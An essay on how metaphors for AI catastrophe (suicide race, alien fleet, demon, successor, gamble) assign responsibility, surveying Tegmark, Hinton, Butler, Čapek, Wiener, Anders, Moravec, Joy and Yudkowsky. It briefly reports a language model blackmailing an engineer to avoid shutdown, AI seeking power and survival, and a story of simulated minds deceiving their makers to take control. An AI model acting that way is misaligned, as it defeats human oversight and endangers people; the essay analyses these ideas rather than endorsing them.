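# Species suicide or alien invasion: how public arguments about AI catastrophe assign responsibility

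## What the two framings say and how a framing assigns responsibility

Some AI researchers warn that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could end humanity. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about how dangerous one would be. The public has heard this warning largely through comparisons, mainly of two kinds. Some speakers describe something humanity does to itself, such as running a race that nobody survives. Others describe an encounter with an outsider, such as an alien species or a demon. The choice of comparison suggests who is to blame and what anyone should do.

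The physicist Max Tegmark gave a well-known short statement of the self-destruction view. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) wrote that the contest between countries to build superintelligence is probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'". The best-known spokesman for the outsider view is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* paraphrases him as arguing that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope.

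Apart from their imagery, the two forecasts are nearly the same. Tegmark expects a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal to protect itself and gather resources, and to wipe out humans as a side effect, much as humans drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating it. Hinton describes the same mechanism in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 session, where he says an AI agent will work out that power and survival help it achieve its other goals. The odds they give are also similar. Tegmark cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, while Hinton says 10 to 20% and calls such numbers gut feelings.

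The two framings therefore do not differ in what they predict, and one can hold both at once, as Tegmark more or less does. Just before the line about suicide, he writes of losing control to "alien digital minds". A little later he describes superintelligence replacing us, and his whole essay rests on a comparison with an incoming asteroid, an almost purely external threat. Others combine the two views explicitly. In 2023 Financial Advisor ran a column called "The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them", and Krattenmaker (2026), in *The alien invasion of our own making*, opens with the words "We created the aliens ourselves".

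### Entman's four functions

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, described what separates one framing from another in his 1993 article *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. He wrote that to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy, though it need not do all four. In his example, American officials and reporters who used the Cold War frame identified foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

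The fleet comparison supplies only some of these four elements. It defines the problem very clearly, as something stronger than us that is on its way, and its remedy is to get ready. It gives no cause, since nobody on Earth sends an invasion fleet, and no grounds for judging any human being, except perhaps one who saw the fleet coming and did nothing. The "suicide race" framing supplies all four elements. The problem is the race, the cause is that people keep running it, the judgement is that they are being colossally foolish, and the obvious remedy is for them to stop.

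Both images convey urgency, but only the runners in a race can choose to slow down. People watching a fleet approach can't delay it and can only use the time they have. This makes the fleet an odd choice for Hinton, whom Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places firmly among those who want to slow AI development. Hinton seems to have picked the image to frighten people rather than to explain the policy. According to the abstract for his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he would speculate on why the public is not more scared.

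### Three senses of responsibility

Entman kept cause and moral judgement apart, but ordinary speech runs them together because "responsible" can mean either. It can also refer to a duty to act. Suppose a washing machine hose bursts and water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. The woman who switched the machine on has causal responsibility because she brought about the flood. Blame usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, about the risk and had a real alternative. She doesn't deserve blame if the hose was new and she had no reason to expect trouble, but she does if a plumber had warned her a month earlier and she put off a cheap repair. The man downstairs did nothing to cause the flood, but he knows where to shut off the water, so he ought to do it. He has forward-looking responsibility, which is the duty to prevent or repair a harm, whoever caused it.

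Hinton has applied all three senses of responsibility to himself. When an interviewer asked whether he regretted his part in pushing humanity into danger, he addressed causal responsibility by saying that AI would have come "a week or two" later without him (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). On blame, he distinguished guilty regret, felt by someone who knew at the time that an act was wrong, from regret in hindsight. He feels no guilty regret because he believed when he started that AI would mostly do good, and he would make the same choice again with the same knowledge. As for the future, he now sees warning people as his mission.

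Hinton's defence from ignorance is better than his defence from delay. Many researchers built AI over decades, as Hinton himself insists, and most of them could say that the field would have lost only a week or two without them. If that excused each of them, then nobody brought about a technology that people plainly made. Ignorance does bear on blame, but it does not excuse anyone who builds these systems after hearing the warnings. Kennedy's article describes one such builder, the AI company Anthropic, which warns of the dangers of its own technology but keeps building it on the ground that China might otherwise get there first. A company in that position has to plead that it had no real alternative, and Hinton told Kennedy that he was not convinced.

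Tegmark uses the word "race" to condemn what is happening, but the word also offers each participant an excuse, because anyone in a race can say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. He concedes that no player can pause alone, and he believes the heads of the AI companies have the best intentions.

### Five framings compared

Other framings are closely related to the two main ones. In the demon image, AI is a hostile power that someone summons and cannot control. In the replacement framing, AI is a successor that humans build and that takes their place, which some people fear and others welcome. The gamble framing presents AI catastrophe as a risk that a few people impose on everyone without consent. Tegmark's essay contains a trace of this framing when he tells readers who think humanity deserves extinction that they may hold that view, but it gives them no right to doom everyone else.

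The table gives the reading that each framing invites if the speaker adds nothing further.

| Framing | Who acts | Who is the victim | Who is at fault | Which remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-suicide | Humanity, usually as "we" | Humanity | Everyone, and so nobody in particular | Stop together, through a pause or a treaty |
| Alien | The AI | Humanity | The AI or nobody; at most, people who ignored the warning | Prepare: build defences or learn to live with the newcomer |
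| Demon | A summoner, then the demon | The summoner and all bystanders | The summoner, for overrating their own control | Do not summon it |
| Replacement | Human builders, then the successor | The humans who lose their place; on the welcoming view, nobody | The builders; on the welcoming view, nobody | Refuse to build it, or bring it up well |
| Gamble | A few companies and their leaders | Everyone else | The few who place the bet | Require consent, or forbid the bet |

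In the species-suicide row, the actor and the victim are the same. But a passenger who dies because the driver steered off a cliff has not committed suicide. If a small number of people are building superintelligence and most of humanity has no say in it, "suicide" is the wrong word for what would happen to most of humanity, and the gamble framing fits better. A defender of "suicide" can answer that voters, customers and investors all help keep the race going. At least some of them do bear causal responsibility, but it is much harder to argue that they are to blame, since most of them know little about the matter and could change little by acting alone.

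The alien and demon rows both end with humans at the mercy of something inhuman, but somebody has to summon a demon. The demon story therefore has a culprit and a moment when that person could have chosen not to act.

The remedy column is the least reliable of the five as a guide to what a given speaker wants. Hinton calls AI systems alien beings but proposes giving them something like a mother's instinct to care for humans, a remedy that belongs with bringing up a successor well. He also wants development to slow down, which belongs with the race. A framing makes some remedies sound natural and others strained, but people can still argue for the strained ones.

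### What the grammar does

Writers assign much of the fault through their choice of subject and verb rather than through the metaphor. The clearest example is the pronoun "we". Krattenmaker's subtitle moves from "We created the aliens ourselves" to the complaint that "now we're letting them take over", but the two uses of "we" can hardly refer to the same people. Engineers and executives at a fairly small number of companies created the systems, while the people letting them take over would seem to be citizens and governments. Using the same pronoun for both groups spreads the engineers' responsibility to the public. Fortune (2026), paraphrasing a speech by Hinton, partly restores the distinction by describing the problem as what kind of beings we are creating, "and who is doing the creating".

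The passive voice lets a writer leave out who is making the AI. The standfirst of Kennedy's article reports Hinton's view that "alien beings" "are being created that could threaten mankind", without saying who is creating them. A verb without a subject can also leave out the maker. In the passage quoted in the Financial Advisor column, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, writes of the likely result "of building a superhumanly smart AI" and mentions no builder. He then writes "If somebody builds a too-powerful AI", which mentions a builder but doesn't identify one, and says that everyone on Earth then dies. If that sentence named a company instead of "somebody", it would state the gamble framing.

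The third device is to make AI the subject of the verb. "It could easily get rid of us," Hinton told Kennedy. In the Digital Watch transcript, he describes a language model "deciding to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off" and adds, "It wasn't trained to do that. It just learned to do that." This description presents the model as acting against the engineer and leaves out the company that trained it.

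It is reasonable to make a system the subject of the verb if it chooses steps towards a goal, just as a dog is the natural subject of "bit". People do not conclude from "the dog bit the postman" that the owner is blameless. So the grammar removes human responsibility only when the speaker leaves out the owner and listeners do not think of one themselves.

Scholars of metaphor have noticed similar effects in milder talk about AI. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, gives the example of calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", which shifts blame from developers to models. It also reports a 2025 article on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that calling an AI system an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor, whereas calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. The overview found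 no academic analysis of the metaphors in AI safety talk. Most of this work is interpretation of texts, and experiments would be needed to test whether a change of wording alters whom readers blame.

### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has made the widest collection of such comparisons. His *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) gathers 55 analogies for AI and notes what each emphasises to policymakers. It sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how humans relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. Maas does not rank them. In his view, an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and the danger is in using one without noticing. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises the argument that each framing highlights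 some features of AI and obscures others.

Four of his separate entries correspond to rows in the table above. "Alien" emphasises inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. "Supernatural entity", which includes demons and god-like AI, emphasises a force beyond human understanding or control. "Our creation" (his example is "mind children") raises the duties of a parent and the question of whether humanity sets a good example. "Next evolutionary stage or successor" draws attention to the long course of history and to transhumanist ethics, which concerns moving beyond the human form.

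Maas classifies "alien" and "supernatural entity" as terms for what AI is, and "our creation" and "successor" as terms for how humans relate to it. Only "our creation" clearly implies that the makers have a duty. A policymaker who thinks of AI as an alien learns something useful, that it may be hard to understand and may deceive, but not who should be responsible for it.

Maas's list of 55 includes neither suicide nor a gamble. The nearest entry is "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", which he connects with the question of whether to pause or halt progress towards advanced AI. The omission is understandable, since he collected descriptions of what AI is like, and "suicide race" describes what people are doing. But a lawmaker who read the whole list would find many descriptions of AI and few of the people who build it.

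In court, the choice of analogy can determine who is liable. Maas's example is Section 230, the part of a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may enjoy some of that protection. If they treat it as a producer of content, the maker is responsible for what the chatbot writes. Outside the courts, the effect is less certain. Maas's column of policy implications gives his own reading of each analogy rather than measured effects. He also notes that campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by focusing on the injuries those weapons cause, but that the same approach has been less successful against "killer robots".

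## Machine successors and nuclear self-destruction, 1863 to 1985

Writers described machines as humanity's successors long before anyone built a computer. The language of species suicide came later, mostly from the nuclear arms race.

### Successors, from Butler to Turing

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had read Darwin and later became a novelist. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He argued that human convenience shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. People also keep making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for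 humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected people to survive, but to live under machines as horses and dogs live under people. The machines would treat humans fairly well because they would need somebody to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Humans might even be better off than before. The machines' dependence on people would end only if machines could reproduce by themselves. Butler thought this was a remote prospect, though he noticed that machines already helped to make machines and that people had every reason to encourage it.

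Butler blames "we", a group so large that each person bears little of the fault. Millions of people tend and improve machines for ordinary reasons, and nobody decides to hand over the world. The machines are innocent too, free of envy, greed and guilt. His remedy is a war to the death in which people destroy every machine. If readers reply that this is impossible, he adds, they prove that their slavery has already begun. The letter is at least half a joke (Butler regrets that courtship between steam engines is still a distant prospect), but that last argument deserves an answer. Being unable to give something up does not show that it rules you, since people cannot give up wheat either and wheat does not rule them.

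The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the successors a will of their own. His play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in Prague the following January, introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers that an island factory sells all over the world. In the second act the robots have surrounded the factory, and in leaflets they call for the extermination of mankind and the preservation of the railways. The managers spend what may be their last hour arguing about whose fault the revolt is.

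Dr Gall, a scientist, first blames Europe's politicians, who turned robots into soldiers. Alquist, the builder, says the crime was making robots at all. He blames the shareholders and their dividends, then science, then Domin the director, himself and "all of us". Another manager, Hallemeier, thinks nobody is to blame, since the robots just changed somehow. Gall then confesses that for three years he has secretly altered the temperament of a few hundred robots, and that he expected something like this to happen. Domin's wife, Helena, insists that he did it because she begged him to. She had hoped that robots would not hate people if they were more like them.

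Busman, who is doing the company's accounts during the siege, dismisses both confessions. He calculates that Gall's robots are about one in a million, so they hardly matter. He thinks the real cause is that the factory made too many robots because the whole world kept ordering them, and that each order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

This explains causal responsibility well, but it does not clear Gall. A few hundred robots could have organised a revolt, although the managers never establish that they did. Of those in the room, Gall is the most clearly to blame, because he foresaw the danger and nobody forced him. Domin is nearly as much to blame. Shortly before the siege, Helena pleaded with him to close the factory, and he answered that this was just the beginning. The customers who placed the orders knew much less.

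Readers of the play have continued to choose between these culprits. In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, the Czech novelist Ivan Klíma blames planners with a messianic streak, and contrasts Domin, who wants to free all mankind from labour, with Alquist, who would rather lay one brick. Blackbird (2022), an American literary journal that reprinted the play, describes it as a story about the profit motive bringing humanity to an end. Čapek himself told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands" (quoted in Jordan, *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*). His comment does not settle which of his characters is right. They put strikingly little blame on the robots, even though the robots have stated in writing that they intend to kill everyone.

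Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, returned to Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC discussion programme. Turing (1951) reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by conversing with each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed the idea. Turing did not blame anyone for this prospect or propose a response to it.

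In another BBC talk that May, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that if machines came to think better than we do, we should feel humbled "as a species" even if we could still switch them off. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. The comparison is odd because nobody is trying to make pigs or rats more intelligent, and it leaves out the people who build the machines.

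Turing discussed the builders' part elsewhere in the talk. He said a programmer can give a machine orders without knowing what will follow, much as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. If the machine then did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing would say the machine had originated it. He was talking about credit, but the same rule applied to harm would move some of the blame from the programmer to the machine. That seems less convincing, because someone who plants seeds without knowing what they are can still be responsible for what grows.

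### Wiener's wishes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held the people who give the orders more responsible. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) also argued that machines can surprise their makers. His evidence was a kind of checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He worried that a machine might work so fast that people would understand what it was doing only after it had finished, when it was too late for that understanding to be useful.

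Wiener explained the danger with stories about magic. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple acquires a charm that grants wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Machinery then kills their son at the factory where he works, and the company sends them £200. In Wiener's modern version, a bottle factory instructed to maximise production makes far more bottles than its owner can sell before he learns that he should have stopped it.

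In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) Wiener wrote that the magic in such tales "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to carry out requests just as literally. On this account the fault lies with the person who used the magic, not with the broom or the paw. Both users were at fault by the usual tests. The boy used a spell he only half knew. The father could not have guessed how the money would come, but he had enough warning to leave the paw alone, because the soldier did all he could to stop him from taking it.

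The company in Jacobs's story could also be held responsible for the death, but Wiener mentions it without pursuing the point. It pays £200 and admits no responsibility. A reader who concentrates on the badly worded wish may forget to ask why the factory's machinery killed a man.

Wiener also tells the *Arabian Nights* tale of the genie, which fits his rule badly. A fisherman opens a sealed jar, and the genie inside has decided, after ages of imprisonment, to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman has made no wish, so better wording would not help him. He survives by tricking the genie back into the jar. The danger is a hostile mind that somebody lets out, as in Elon Musk's later talk of summoning a demon.

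Wiener's remedies suit cases where a machine follows its instructions too literally. He thought people should work out what they really want before they start the machine, and keep a way to step in while it runs. He said he would hate to ride in an automatic car without a handle for taking over. He put less trust in fail-safe designs, which are meant to make a breakdown harmless, because they work only against dangers that someone has already recognised.

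He did not want research to stop, but he condemned "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because a machine can take over responsibility for a dangerous decision. He compared them to the members of a firing squad, some of whom receive blank cartridges so that each can think he may not have killed anyone. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way.

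Wiener suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because humanity probably wouldn't survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules of the game defined victory without mentioning survival, the machine might win on points while destroying its own side. Wiener compared the people setting up the game to the man in Jacobs's story who wishes for £200 without specifying that his son should live. That man loses his own child, whereas most of the people killed in a nuclear war would have had no part in setting up the game.

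### How nuclear weapons became "our" suicide

Only three governments had nuclear weapons in July 1955, when Bertrand Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had also signed. The manifesto led to Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear war. Its signatories speak as "members of the species Man" and ask, "Shall we put an end to the human race", or shall mankind renounce war? The manifesto doesn't use the word "suicide", but it implies the idea, because the "we" who would end the human race would also die.

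The signatories used this "we" because they wanted a hearing in both Washington and Moscow. They promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one side more than the other, and naming a culprit would have alienated one of them. But their closing resolution urges "the governments of the world", rather than humanity as a whole, to settle disputes peacefully.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto calls for abolishing war, not only nuclear weapons. It argues that both sides would start making H-bombs as soon as fighting began, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side that made them would beat a side that did not. It still supports a treaty against nuclear weapons as a first step, since one would reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack. Two signatories added reservations in footnotes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling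 differences between States", and the American geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, developed the "we" into a theory. In his 1957 essay *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he tells readers to remind themselves every morning that the possible apocalypse "is our work". He includes the politicians and generals, who "too are 'we'". He argues that human beings can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. A person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but has no difficulty killing a hundred thousand people, because nobody can picture what that means. Leaders cannot imagine these effects either, so nobody is an expert on the end of the world, and nobody may tell the public to leave the matter to those in charge.

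Anders therefore uses "we" mainly to demand a say. As a remedy, he proposes that people stretch their moral imagination and find the courage to be afraid. He supports getting rid of the bombs but does not think it enough, since people would still know how to build them. He thinks people must also resolve never to use them, and renew that resolve every day for as long as humanity exists.

Anders is too lenient on the people with the launch orders when he says that their incompetence is not their fault. A general who cannot imagine a hundred thousand deaths can still read the number. Anders does, however, also call it criminal negligence to know of the danger and carry on as if one did not.

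Jonathan Schell, a writer for *The New Yorker*, brought the collective "we" to a mass readership with *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He admitted that nobody could be sure a nuclear war would kill everyone, but argued that the possibility was enough, because we have no right to gamble when losing would mean that nobody ever gets another chance. His argument resembles the gamble framing, except that his "we" places the bet as well as losing it. He described everyone as an underwriter of the slaughter, that is, someone who backs a venture that others carry out. That description fits an American voter and taxpayer reasonably well, but it is hard to see how it fits a farmer in Kenya. As a remedy, Schell wanted full disarmament and an end to national sovereignty, which amounted to reinventing politics.

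### Authors and victims

Anders had already made the best objection to talk of humanity's "suicide" in a 1956 book. *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, a Spanish version of the theses he wrote after a Berlin seminar in 1959, reprints the passage in a note by its Mexican editors. Anders says it would be absurd to claim that most of humanity wanted, planned or made the bomb. He also thinks the phrase "suicide of humanity" is dangerous, because it gives an excellent alibi to the few who really do control the bomb's manufacture and use. If everyone is an accomplice, no one in particular is guilty, and Anders insists that some people are. The same objection is raised in the dispute over who "we" are when the danger is AI.

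This is hard to reconcile with the essay Anders published a year later, in which the men in charge are "we" again. His editors reconcile the two by separating responsibility for making the bomb, which belongs to a few, from responsibility for stopping its makers, which belongs to everyone. That fits the rest of the 1956 passage, where he says that even an innocent person becomes guilty by failing to warn those who do not yet see. Grelz, in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that the same book anticipated the idea of global responsibility in the work of the philosophers Karl Jaspers and Hans Jonas.

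In his first thesis, Anders declares that since Hiroshima "we" have been all-powerful, because we can destroy the planet, and also powerless, because we can be wiped out at any moment. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) resolves this paradox by splitting "we" into the people who can destroy the world and the majority who can do nothing about it.

The people who carry out the work stand between the leaders and the powerless. From 1959 to 1961 Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who gave the go-ahead signal for the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders saw Eatherly as guilty without guilt, because he had done a routine job whose effects he could not grasp.

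The American philosopher John Somerville popularized a different word, "omnicide", meaning the killing of everyone. He mainly objected to calling a nuclear exchange a "war", but the word also avoids a problem with "suicide", which implies that the killer and the victim are the same. "Omnicide", like "homicide", means only that somebody kills, so it leaves room to ask who, though people can use it without asking. Rosalie Bertell, a nun and cancer researcher who used the word in *No Immediate Danger* (1985), described omnicide as the ultimate human rejection of the gift of life, which again makes humanity both killer and victim.

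None of these writers could blame the bomb, because a bomb has no aims and does nothing until people build it and set it off. Anders came closest. In his theses, the enemy is the atomic situation itself rather than any country, and former enemies should become allies against it. But a situation has no aims either. In his 1957 essay, he writes of the "maxims" and "motives" of instruments. He says a high official who searched his own conscience would find nothing especially evil there, but the "inner life" of his weapons is that of Herostratus, the Greek who burned down a temple. Yet Anders adds that in practice the instruments' motives are the user's own. Every inquiry into nuclear guilt therefore ended by blaming human beings, and the only argument was about which ones. The exception was Wiener's learning machine, which would control the button and decide for itself when to press it, in pursuit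 of a victory that somebody else had defined.

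## Mind children, alien messages and demons, 1988 to 2022

### Moravec's heirs and Joy's inventors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected much the same successors as Butler but looked forward to them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he foresaw our "artificial progeny" usurping the human race. He reasoned that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture has so far needed people to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, and human DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race".

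The word "usurped" normally implies an accusation, but Moravec accuses nobody, because he regards the machines as heirs. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that robots would be a continuation of us, and that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

The comparison with children fits Moravec's forecast poorly, because the robots more or less do away with their human parents. He imagines a robot-run company that goes out of business and leaves its research division in space unsupervised. The machines there compete, evolve and are eventually tempted to use the Earth for their own purposes. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The company is clearly to blame in this story, as a mining company would be if it abandoned a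 leaking dam and people downstream were flooded, so "inheritance" is the wrong word for the result.

Moravec's defence was that nobody can stop progress. He told Platt that people like him are "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". But in the same interview he said that nobody would impose the robots on anyone, because people would choose to buy one for the housework and then choose each upgrade. These two defences conflict. If customers choose, they share causal responsibility, as Busman said of the factory's customers in *R.U.R.*, although someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to extinction. Moravec also thought some choices mattered, since he called the crafting of these machines, and of the laws to control them, the most important thing humanity would ever do.

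Moravec could avoid the question of blame if the machines were us. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new. *Mind Children* describes how a robot surgeon might copy a person's mind into a computer, layer by layer. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, pointed out that individuals would then live forever while mankind vanished, so that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". This would be close to species suicide, although the people committing it would believe they were saving their own lives.

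Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, rejected the family comparison in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He thought a robot's existence would be so unlike ours that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He quoted a harsher passage from Moravec's later work, which described how northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. Moravec wrote that robot industries in a completely free market would likewise bid up the price of land and energy until humans could not afford to live.

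Joy worried about genetic engineering and molecular-scale machines as well as robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also pointed out that the atomic scientists had been racing Hitler, but the new inventors had no enemy to blame and were driven by habit, profit and curiosity. Joy quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that a species had for the first time become a danger to itself "by its own voluntary actions".

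That is the species-suicide framing, but Joy narrowed the "we" to people like himself. He wrote that he felt a deeper personal responsibility for the work he might yet do, rather than for what he had already done. This forward-looking responsibility was conditional. If he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop making it. He had not stopped, although he also wrote that he might be creating tools for the technology that replaces our species, which seems to meet his condition.

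He proposed "relinquishment", giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He wanted inspections, and he wanted scientists and engineers to take an oath like the one doctors take and to have the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

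Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose talk of people merging with robots had first alarmed Joy, soon replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were a better answer than relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy ignorant of earlier work and described relinquishment as unrealistic. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but accepted that scientists and engineers have a responsibility to join the discussion.

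If the technology were inevitable, its inventors would have no alternative and would deserve much less blame. The American decision to give up biological weapons shows that a government can renounce a technology, but it is a weak precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but secretly kept a huge programme going, and Joy admitted that technologies with large commercial markets would be much harder to police.

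### The space of possible minds

According to Platt, Moravec expected robots to keep many human values because they would grow out of our programming, as a child grows from its parents' DNA. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was a serious mistake and used aliens to explain why. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the underlying idea back to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman on the structure of the space of possible minds.

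In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that complex biological machinery, including the machinery of emotion, has to be almost universal within a species that reproduces sexually. If an organ needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole organ, so natural selection would have little effect on it. Because other people's minds work much like our own, we can predict them by imagining ourselves in their place. We can make predictions about an AI in the same way, but we have no reason to trust them.

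His example was old science fiction magazine covers showing a giant insect from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists never asked why an insect would want her. Yudkowsky also cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still pictured it in human terms, though less so than when they heard the same stories about God.

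Two years later, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, now on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. He wrote that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns against imagining AIs as a "weird tribe that lives across the river" with peculiar customs. The same argument counts against imagining AI as an alien species, because a species from another planet would presumably have a shared nature that visitors could study, and on this view "AI" has none.

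Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine might care only about making paperclips. He thought its motives could be less human than those of a green, scaly alien, because the alien would have evolved and would probably care about things such as food and injury.

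Engineers do not pick minds at random, so the size of the space of possible minds does not by itself show that an AI is likely to have strange motives. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the language models behind chatbots humanity's "first contact" with intelligence that is not animal. But he adds that they remain rooted in human intelligence because they learn by imitating human text. Commercial pressure then shapes them to solve problems and win users' approval. Knowing about people and companies should therefore help somewhat in predicting these systems, though less than it helps in predicting a colleague.

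This argument doesn't address who would be at fault if an AI did harm. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) even puts humans in the AI's position. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to blink in patterns that encode pictures, at one bit per second, with ten years between pictures. Over millennia people work out the physics of the senders' universe and conclude that their own world is a simulation running on the senders' computers. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim. People pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the senders' internet and trick one of them into mixing some vials, which produce tiny machines under human control. For the senders, this takes three days from the start of the conversation.

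Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his data. A summary of Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), a film of the story, likewise says it is about the strategic advantages of superintelligence. A reader could blame the humans, who deceive their makers, or the aliens, who built a simulated world full of minds and let it go online. Yudkowsky condemns neither, and he writes that the aliens "weren't very smart, you see".

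When he did discuss human error, in the 2006 chapter, he blamed overconfidence. Few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, he argued, but someone might press it believing it did something else. Not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly, he wrote, if you know that you don't know. Bostrom opens his book with a fable on the same theme, in which sparrows look for an owl to help with their nests and put off working out how to tame it. The map of minds doesn't include this point about blame, but it is compatible with it, because builders who accept that a mind may be unpredictable cannot later plead that it surprised them.

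### The alien text message

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about AI, to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The passage that people remembered, which Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, imagines a superior alien civilisation sending humanity a text message to say it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity replies, "OK, call us when you get here", and promises to leave the lights on.

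The fault in this joke lies with the people who send the casual reply, since the aliens have done nothing wrong and even gave advance notice. The four scientists say humanity is treating AI in more or less the same way. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Hawking, Russell and Tegmark advised, used the heading *Complacency in the face of AI risk* for its notice of the article.

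The article called for more research because, it said, little serious work was going on outside a few small non-profit institutes. It named four, including CSER. Its authors' connection with CSER helps to explain why they asked for research, though it does not make their complaint false. Like Hinton's invasion fleet, the joke includes nobody who could be asked to slow down. Yet the same article described recent AI products as symptoms of an "IT arms race", so its authors knew that people were racing to develop AI.

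The version Wei quotes ends with the question of what "all of us" can do, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The version on *The Independent*'s own site omits the second phrase, so its ending doesn't mention the people who could do most.

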